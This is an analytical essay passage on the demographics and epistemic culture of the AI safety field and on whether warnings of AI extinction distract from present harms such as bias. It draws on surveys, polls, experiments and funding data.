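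Thorstad and Price disagree most about how strong the argument for concern about AI must be. Thorstad says that the unprecedented level of international concern should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. Price says that a weaker one is enough because the possible disaster is so large. Price's rule seems right for deciding whether to investigate a danger, which costs little, and Thorstad's for deciding whether to stop an industry or take money from the poor. Price also relies on the judgement of experts, so he cannot ignore a sceptic who finds a gap in the experts' reasons.

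Thorstad doesn't discuss eugenics, white men, marketing or the motives of billionaires in his paper. He is hardly an outsider, since he edited a collection of essays on longtermism with Hilary Greaves. He has complained elsewhere that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but he doesn't argue that here. Yet he reaches a conclusion close to Torres's, suggesting that doubts about the danger make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

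Doubting the danger is therefore separate from doubting the people who fear it. Someone who accepts Thorstad's reasoning can lower the probability in the table without having an opinion about Silicon Valley. Chowdhury's account of the doomers, if accepted, is a reason to trust their estimates less, but the reader still needs another estimate. Most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for a model that discriminates against Black tenants, and that gap would remain even if Turner proved that advanced machines will seek power over people.

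## Who works on AI safety, and who shares its fears

Rumman Chowdhury was explaining the views of a few famous men when she said that people who fear extinction are usually wealthy, white or male enough to escape inequality. How well her description fits other people depends on whether they work on AI safety or simply share its fears. The people who work on it are mostly men and, in effective altruism at least, mostly white. But in the United States, women are about as likely as men to fear extinction, and Black, Hispanic and poorer Americans are the most likely to fear it strongly.

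### Counting the people who do the work

No register of AI safety workers exists, so every figure describes people who chose to answer a survey or apply for a place. The effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the field's recruits, has surveyed its members regularly since 2014. In the 2024 survey, which 2,078 people answered, 68.8% of those who gave their gender were men and 26.3% were women. Of those who gave their ethnicity, 75% were white and 10.3% were Asian. The white share fell from 83.4% in 2018, while the share of men hardly changed. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, most often Oxford, Cambridge or Harvard.

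About 40% fewer people answered the survey than in 2022. Its organisers say they can't tell how representative it is, because nobody knows the movement's true membership, and they suspect that less committed members are less likely to reply. Many respondents care mainly about poverty or farm animals and have nothing to do with AI.

Surveys of safety researchers themselves are much smaller. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 people who work on alignment. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, so only a dozen or so respondents were women. In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, the ratio was two to one. Berg and colleagues recruited both groups by posting on online forums. One reader thought this would attract junior people with time to spare, and the team replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers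 had funding for their work.

The newest figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with safety research mentors in each cohort. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four cohorts, the latest of which ran in the summer of 2026:

| Cohort | Applicants who gave their gender | Women among them | Women among those who met the mentors' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
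| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 47 |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 56 |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 68 |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 107 |

About 2,200 people applied to the latest cohort, so its row omits more than a third of them. In that cohort, 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women met the standard, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the imbalance therefore exists before anyone applies, and it is slowly shrinking.

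### The same skew in the rest of AI

Women are underrepresented throughout computing, so a similar imbalance in AI safety is little evidence of anything particular to that field. Women earn between a fifth and a quarter of American doctorates in computer science. The website *A Data Story*, an unsigned compilation of other people's statistics, reports that women make up 22% of the AI workforce and 12% of AI researchers worldwide. These figures are rough and depend on who counts as a researcher.

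McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) provide a better-documented comparison in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which they surveyed 1,013 authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences. They did not set out to measure the make-up of the field, but their percentages for men, for women and for everyone together imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. The proportion of men among safety researchers therefore looks similar to that among other people in AI. MATS applicants are slightly less male than these experts, while the alignment researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed are more male.

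The charge that AI safety is unusually white is more plausible than the charge that it is unusually male, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. The think tank MacroPolo used papers from a 2022 conference to trace where leading AI researchers took their first degrees, and found that those in American institutions were about as likely to have studied in China as in the United States. Effective altruism, which is 75% white and 10% Asian, doesn't resemble that workforce, but the comparison is loose because most effective altruists are not AI researchers. MATS found its own data on race hard to interpret, since most groups were small and many applicants in one cohort had not answered.

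Black researchers are scarce on all sides of the debate. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 experts, but too few were Black or Hispanic to report their answers separately. About three-quarters of the experts said that AI designers take white adults' perspectives into account at least somewhat well. Half said so of Asian adults' perspectives, and fewer said so of Black or Hispanic adults'. The gap was similar between men's perspectives (75%) and women's (44%).

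### Who is afraid of extinction

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its answers by group, with the two milder and the two stronger options added together, were:

| Group | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
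|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 533 | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 565 | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| White | 722 | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Black | 141 | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 254 | 15% | 43% | 46% | 11% |

In every group, between 43% and 49% were at least somewhat concerned. The groups differed in how strongly people felt and how many had no opinion. Black and Hispanic respondents were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be very concerned. The poll included so few Black and Hispanic respondents that each figure could be off by about nine points, and the gap is only just too large to put down to chance. The respondents also came from a panel of volunteers, weighted to match the population.

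These numbers are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of Crawford's argument, that rich white men fear a superintelligence because nothing else threatens them. White people were less likely than Black or Hispanic people to be very concerned, and people with family incomes of $50,000 or more were less likely to be than people with lower incomes. In a separate YouGov poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about some technology ending humanity, about the same as the 41% of all Americans who were.

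The polls give more support to the modest reading, which is about the danger people put first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. While 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% do not quite believe it, or they think that voters can do nothing about it. Either way, telling a pollster that extinction is likely is weak evidence of the kind of fear that makes someone change career.

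Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers themselves take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so the result did not favour their own side. It suggests that ordinary people rank the dangers of AI more like Gebru than like Hinton.

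Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) and found that women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others about AI's negative effects. Concern also varies widely between countries. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans.

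The survey data behind *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) don't support the assumption, sometimes made by critics, that loss of control worries men while bias worries women. Women made up 51% of the 1,400 people who named loss of human agency as a risk of AI and 46% of the 676 who named bias. However, "loss of human agency" covers much milder things than a machine takeover.

### The white male effect

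Psychologists who study risk would have predicted some of this. In the best-known early study, *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz surveyed 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite Americans. White women saw much more danger than white men, but nonwhite women and men gave similar answers. A biological difference between the sexes seems an unlikely explanation, since it would have to affect only white people.

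Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, called this pattern the "white male effect". They noted that the earlier result came mainly from about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low, while other white men judged them much as everyone else did. According to Science News' *Risky Business*, the men who saw the least danger also trusted experts more and resisted giving the public a say in official decisions about risk. In their own national survey, Finucane and colleagues found that white men again stood apart, but that the pattern was more complicated than it first seemed. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* recounts that Asian men, for instance, resembled white men in their view of certain risks.

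Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that people who feel vulnerable and think society distributes danger unfairly may see more danger. *Discrimination, vulnerability, and justice in the face of risk* examined this possibility with a survey of 1,192 Americans. The other is that the unworried men, who tend to dislike egalitarian politics, may play down a hazard when admitting it would threaten industries or customs that their standing depends on. Neither explanation predicts a group of unusually frightened white men. Among well-known figures in AI, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up its development, fits the pattern much better than Yudkowsky does.

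AI fits the pattern as far as sex goes. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that 22% of American men but only 11% of women expect AI to be good for society over the next 20 years. McClain and colleagues found an even wider gap among experts, with 63% of the men but 36% of the women expecting AI to benefit the country.

Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and their colleagues surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians to find out why women see more risk in AI than men do. According to Caltech, where Alvarez works, attitudes to risk and exposure to it help explain the gap. ScienceBlog reports a modest difference: on a ten-point scale of whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The difference disappeared when the researchers described AI's effect on jobs as certain. Magistro told Northeastern University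 (2026) that "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". If she is right, a danger whose probability nobody can measure should worry women somewhat more than men, and YouGov's figures offer slight support for this.

The findings on race fit the theory less well. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American study, found that being a woman predicted a more negative view of AI on every measure, but being white did not predict views on any of them. YouGov's survey departed further from the usual pattern, with 48% of white people expecting AI's overall effect on society to be negative, compared with 39% of Hispanic and 30% of Black people. Yet the same white respondents were the least likely to be very concerned about extinction. People can evidently think AI will make life worse without thinking it will cause extinction, and vice versa. YouGov reports race and sex separately,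 so its figures do not show the views of white men, the subject of the theory.

### What experts believe, and what predicts it

The public's fears may come more from films than from knowledge, so comparing experts with one another would be a fairer test of the bolder reading. Many AI researchers with no connection to safety take the risk of extinction seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers that asked about extinction or a similar disaster in four ways. The median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the final page, which is evidence against some critics' suspicion that sceptics had given up halfway. A larger worry is that only about 15% of the researchers invited took part.

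Background does seem to affect what experts expect. In the 2016 version of the survey, researchers educated in Asia gave a median of 30 years until machines could outperform people at every task, while those educated in North America gave 74. The question was about the speed of progress, not its danger, but such a wide gap among people who read the same papers is a reason for caution about treating one country's experts as a neutral sample.

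Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that engagement in effective altruism was by far the best predictor of which causes members ranked highest. Highly engaged members gave AI a higher priority, while less engaged ones put more weight on climate change, global health and poverty. Demographics such as sex and race played a limited role, although women and non-binary people gave somewhat higher ratings to climate change, mental health and poverty.

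The movement may persuade people as they become more involved, or it may retain those who already agreed and lose the rest. A smaller survey of AI experts is similarly hard to interpret. In it, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers will say this is because the sceptics have not heard the argument, while critics will say that people acquire the worry as they learn the vocabulary.

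### How the community makes its experts

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied how people acquire both. Their paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), appeared in the same issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's. It is mainly about how people in the field form their beliefs, and much less about who those people are. Ahmed and her colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a network whose members share moral commitments, methods and standards of evidence. They examine four of its institutions: online forums with career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

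Each of the four can strengthen the others. A student who takes advice from 80,000 Hours may read forecasts that put a high probability on dangerous AI, win a grant from a donor who trusts those forecasts, and publish on a forum whose readers have followed the same path. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and government, where they bring the community's assumptions into debates that outsiders believe are independent. *Whose Safety?* summarises the paper as describing a field that is lively but insular and has grown mainly outside universities.

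A funder can invite criticism by offering a prize and still control which criticism is rewarded. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its staff's estimates of the risks from AI. Few grant-makers offer so much for criticism of their own views. But the staff would also have decided which arguments were good enough to change their minds. Entrants who wanted to win had good reason to argue in probabilities, as the staff did, and little reason to question that approach.

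Funders also seem to affect what effective altruists believe about one another. The survey that accompanied the study by Berg and colleagues asked them how promising they found various causes and how they thought other members of the community would answer. Most placed global health and animal welfare at the top but predicted that the community would favour AI. They expected AI risk to average 4.43 on a five-point scale, but it averaged 3.84. The surveyors suggested that people had inferred the community's opinion from where its largest donors put their money. If so, critics and members both overestimate how much the community agrees about AI.

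Much of what Ahmed and her colleagues describe is ordinary in science. Immunologists also have their own conferences, jargon and funders, and hire people who think immunology is worth doing. But immunologists can test most of their claims within a few years, whereas no one can check a forecast of extinction in time to correct the forecaster. AI safety therefore depends more than most fields on outside criticism. It may be less insular than it was. *Whose Safety?* found 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, so reviewers from outside the community have accepted a good deal of its work.

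### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside

Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk" in December 2021, when both worked at institutes that studied existential risk, she at Oxford and he at Cambridge. They thought the subject was vital but the dominant way of studying it, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", was unfit for the task. They identified the approach's main components as transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism.

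Cremer and Kemp argued that scholars of extinction did not need that moral outlook, which few people share, and that tying the two together biased the choice of risks to study. They also objected to vague definitions, the neglect of established methods for assessing disasters, and drastic remedies such as mass surveillance, which might do more harm than the dangers they were meant to prevent. Since everyone would have to live with the results, they wanted more democratic ways of deciding which risks to accept.

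Cremer and Kemp then described in a post on the effective altruists' forum how colleagues had treated the draft. Many had read it carefully, disagreed politely and improved it. Others had accused the two of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Cremer and Kemp said some senior scholars had urged them not to publish, because criticism of central figures might offend donors and cost them or their institutes money. They said they did not know whether this fear was justified. They also said they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

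Outsiders have only the authors' account of these private conversations, and a colleague may advise against publishing a paper because he thinks it is weak. But the worry about donors does harm even if it is mistaken. A scholar who expects to lose a grant will keep quiet even if the grant-maker would not have minded, and the grant-maker will never learn what she would have said. Bender feared the same chilling effect in AI ethics after Google dismissed Gebru. A few companies have the influence there that a few philanthropists have in this field.

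### Reports of sexual harassment

On 3 February 2023, less than a month after Bostrom apologised for his 1996 email, TIME reported that seven women connected with effective altruism had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Several of the women partly blamed the movement. Most of its members were men, and members were often one another's colleagues, housemates, lovers and funders, so a woman who complained about a man might risk her job and home. Some also said that others had treated their complaints as a puzzle to debate, and that men had used the community's enthusiasm for open relationships to pressure younger women.

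The Centre for Effective Altruism already had staff who dealt with complaints and could ban people from its events. Later that month a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the centre, resigned after acknowledging that he was the influential man in one of the accounts. A member of the complaints staff who had known about the incident apologised for mistakes in her handling of it. The charity's boards hired an outside law firm to investigate. Many members were appalled, but others objected that TIME had blamed a large, scattered movement for the conduct of a few men, some of whom had only slight connections with it.

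Seven accounts cannot show whether harassment is more common in effective altruism than elsewhere, and these did not concern only AI safety work. The American National Academies concluded in 2018 that more than half of women on university staff had experienced some form of harassment, most often insulting remarks. The women's explanation still deserves attention because in effective altruism an employee's landlord, boyfriend and grant-maker may all be friends of her manager, which is rare in a normal firm.

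Harassment can also distort the other figures, because women who leave the movement over how its men behave are unlikely to answer its next survey. When the movement asked members about their concerns, women and non-binary people were more likely than men to complain of too much attention to AI and longtermism. If people with that complaint also leave more often, the community will come to agree about AI even if no one changes their mind.

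### What a head count can prove

None of these facts about the members shows whether AI could kill everyone, but they do affect how much the field's agreement is worth as evidence. Statisticians have a simple way to show why. Suppose that n people estimate the same risk, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

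n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 researchers with a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives two. Recruiting another 1,000 people with the same background would barely change either figure, but recruiting a few who make different mistakes could help a great deal. Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety, and it can't be inferred from agreement alone, because people also agree when they have all looked at good evidence. The formula also applies to critics who have read the same feminist philosophers and cite one another.

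Sex and race are useful here only to the extent that people who differ in them tend to make different errors, and the EA surveys suggest that involvement in the movement matters more.

Self-selection also makes safety researchers' estimates weaker evidence. People who think AI might kill everyone are far more likely than others to make a career of preventing it, so safety researchers would give high estimates even if the danger were slight. The 5% estimate from AI researchers in general is therefore better evidence than any figure from safety researchers, despite the survey's low response rate. But that survey is biased too, because people who think the danger is remote are freer to take well-paid jobs building AI.

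Who works in a field may affect the questions its researchers ask. Among 719 applicants to two earlier MATS cohorts, interest in interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) leaned most towards men, while interest in governance leaned most towards women. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, women were less inclined than men to think in terms of controlling AI systems and more inclined to think about coexisting with them, but the survey included so few women that this is very weak evidence.

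Silva and Oduro offer larger numbers in *Whose Safety?*, but their method produces part of the result. In their sample, 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They had a language model assign each paper to a single category. They defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A safety team's paper on racial bias would therefore usually have counted as ethics.

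Their finding about methods is less vulnerable to this problem. They report that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, which a researcher can make without leaving the office. Such measurements are suited to testing whether a model hides its intentions, but they can't reveal what a tenant in Detroit or a content moderator in Nairobi has noticed about the same model. A team that included friends of such people would probably be quicker to ask them.

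## Whether extinction warnings displace attention to present harms

The distraction argument is probably the objection to AI safety that critics make most often. They argue that people have limited attention and governments have limited time, so warnings of extinction may leave less of both for present harms, such as a computer program wrongly rejecting a tenant. Someone can accept this argument and still believe that AI might kill everyone. The argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

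### What critics say is being displaced

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023. On 31 March, DAIR (2023) published a reply by the "Stochastic Parrots" authors to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling machine-made images and text, which their own paper had recommended in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

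They said the letter had ignored three things: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people gaining a great deal of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they train their models and answer for what the models produce. They also wanted a say for the people these systems affect, including migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told a reporter, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

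The *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised appeared that June. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. A week later the *Washington Post*, in an article Price also cites, called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". In *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender more specifically accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

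By 2026 Gebru had extended the complaint to national security. According to Fakti.bg, she warned that if security becomes the only way people think about AI, decisions about it can disappear from public debate. She wanted citizens to help decide which technologies people build, who is accountable for them and what limits apply.

Some AI executives make the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved everyone's full attention, and Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected to the focus on doomsday at the British government's AI summit in 2023. A company that doesn't want its next model inspected has an obvious reason to call inspection a distraction. That motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes it harder to believe that talk of extinction simply serves the industry.

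Critics suggest that extinction warnings might change at least four things: what the public worries about, what researchers study, where donors send money, and what governments do. Each possible effect needs different evidence, because some of the resources involved are scarcer than others. A person can easily worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with time for only one bill may have to choose between them.

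### The missing comparison

Swoboda and colleagues state the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

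One analysis tests the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms by examining whether each alleged effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT is the most likely cause, and it would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. A growing industry could also, in principle, pay for work on both kinds of harm. The analysis concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accepts that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator who worries mainly about bias might make developers clean up their training data, which would do little to stop a system from escaping control.

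Their questions about causes are good ones, but their conclusion relies too much on evidence that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. The critics claim that interest would have grown more without the warnings. Interest in almost everything about AI increased after ChatGPT, so steady or growing interest in present harms is weak evidence that the warnings drew no attention away from them.

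Critics seldom explain how extinction warnings would draw attention away from present harms. One exception is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and his co-authors in Noema, which argues that institutions as well as individuals have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the attention given to extinction would otherwise go to biased software or to something unrelated, such as celebrity divorces. Attention to one danger can also increase attention to another from the same technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, campaigners who feared nuclear war also publicised the radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and each concern strengthened the other.

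### Three experiments on public opinion

The claim that extinction warnings displace public attention has been tested most carefully. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through an online panel between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

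Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered concern about present harms. The table shows how ratings of present harms changed compared with the control group. The figure in brackets is roughly how often chance alone would produce so large a difference, after correcting for the many comparisons. By convention, researchers look for a figure below 0.05.

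| Rating of present harms | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

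Only one of the seven results suggests that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction judged the impact of present harms to be lower, perhaps because those harms seemed small in comparison. The larger June experiment did not repeat this result. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so its findings are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in May. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

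The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about attention, because someone can rate both dangers ten out of ten and still only have time to campaign against one. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings. The treatment was also brief. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from seeing a year of front pages, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through the coverage of 2023.

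Hoes is more cautious than the title of the University of Zurich article, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She says in it that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiment was on newspaper readers, so it cannot show how a foundation or a ministry will spend its budget.

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a study of attention outside the laboratory, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the safety camp. The study compared Google searches before, during and after the burst of news about extinction that spring. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League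 by 0.3, while searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Well-known critics also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before.

The author called this evidence weak, since something else may have driven both kinds of search. Searches for critics also may not reflect attention to the harms they describe. Some people who looked up Bender may have just heard her dismiss the idea of a robot apocalypse, and may never have read about biased software.

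Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI hype, praised Hoes and Gilardi's article when it came out and wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the article was not the reason.

### What researchers study

*Whose Safety?* has the best figures on research. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers with a language model, giving it only the titles and abstracts.

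| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers analysed | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |
| Papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 | 24 |

Silva and Oduro describe safety as overshadowing ethics, and safety did overtake ethics in 2025. Most of the growth in safety research came after the release of ChatGPT, and the number of papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Ethics research also grew. It produced nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and its share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout. Together the two fields grew from about 5% of papers to more than 12%, so it was the share of research on neither subject that fell. Race-focused papers quadrupled and remained at 5% to 7% of ethics research every year.

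A critic can reply that ethics research should have grown faster. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots during these years, so one might have expected research on the harm chatbots do to take up a larger share of the conferences. Safety research may have attracted the doctoral students who would have done that work. The figures neither support this nor rule it out. Finding out would require following individual researchers and asking what work they gave up.

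The numbers also depend heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly and put most work on reliability in a separate category. Some of the boundaries are debatable. For example, a method for training a model without exposing personal data counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts personal data from a language model counts as safety. A second language model agreed with the first on whether to keep or drop 98% of the papers. After correcting for chance, the two agreed much less on whether a paper's main concern was safety or ethics, so the totals are less precise than they look.

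The contents of the two categories should trouble both sides. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 28 were mainly about the most catastrophic topics: 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that may be hostile, and one on biological weapons. The 254 papers focused on race outnumber these about nine to one. So few conference papers are about catastrophe that the topic can't have drawn many researchers away from studying discrimination. Most of the growth was in methods for working out what goes on inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and training them to behave.

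Safety researchers justify their field by the danger of extinction, yet they publish little that is directly about it. They can answer that understanding and training models helps prevent a catastrophe, much as research on metal fatigue prevents plane crashes without mentioning them. They can also point out that Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where tests for dangerous capabilities usually appear. Both answers are reasonable, but methods for understanding and training models also make chatbots more reliable and easier to sell, so research on them may have grown as much because of commercial demand as because of fear of extinction.

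Of the 4,226 ethics papers, only 58 were mainly about labour and data work and 27 about surveillance and policing, which are among the harms that DAIR emphasises most. Another 949 were about privacy. Data labellers in Nairobi therefore receive very little attention from the field that is supposed to study them, and it is hard to blame this on extinction warnings from writers such as Nick Bostrom. Race is also nearly absent from the safety papers, but that is not evidence that safety research took anything away from research on race.

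AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, sorting the papers by keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. Only about one paper in ten used the vocabulary of both fields, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

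The divide is less complete than this suggests, because 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Someone may write about fairness one year and jailbreaks the next, with different colleagues each time. The network can't show that one field displaces the other, since two groups that rarely work together may both be growing, as these were. But the separation does give funders and officials a reason to treat safety and ethics as alternatives. Roytburg and Miller warn that policy and safety tests increasingly reproduce the same split.

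### Where the money comes from

Work on extinction risk has attracted some very large sums. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens reportedly worth about $665 million. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, more than ten times DAIR's initial budget of $3.7 million.

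But DAIR is one small institute, and the foundations that support work on present harms have large budgets. On 1 November 2023, when concern about extinction was near its height, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment over five years. There is no published total for funding on either present harms or extinction risk, and many grants could count as both, so the ratio between them can't be calculated precisely.

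Grants to particular organisations are easier to follow over time. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The Algorithmic Justice League received $570,000 over five years in 2021 and later $1.33 million over three years. Both groups therefore received more money per year after the extinction warnings than before. Foundations plan their grants months ahead, so this doesn't rule out a slower effect.

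American government funding provides a closer comparison. From 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon together offered up to $20 million for research on fairness in AI. The programme made its last awards in early 2022. A year later the foundation announced a programme of about the same size on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The order of events fits the distraction argument, but Amazon had agreed from the start to fund the fairness programme for only three years.

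The effect on funding also depends on what donors would otherwise have supported. Dustin Moskovitz funded malaria nets before he funded AI safety, and he would probably have spent more on nets, pandemics or farm animals if nobody had worried about AI. The people most likely to have lost funding because of his interest in extinction are therefore those in poor countries whom AI has not harmed. This is close to Torres's complaint about longtermism but differs from DAIR's.

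Companies give products priority over both kinds of work. Microsoft dismissed a team that worked on AI ethics in March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its software. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its own team for controlling superintelligence, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, more than a hundred times what the ten foundations pledged that year. That investment is the most obvious source of money that could have paid for research on biased software.

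### What governments did

The critics' best early example for the claim that extinction warnings displace attention to present harms in law is the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered misuse, unexpected advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with present harms. A critic might fairly answer that discrimination by software sold worldwide is also an international problem.

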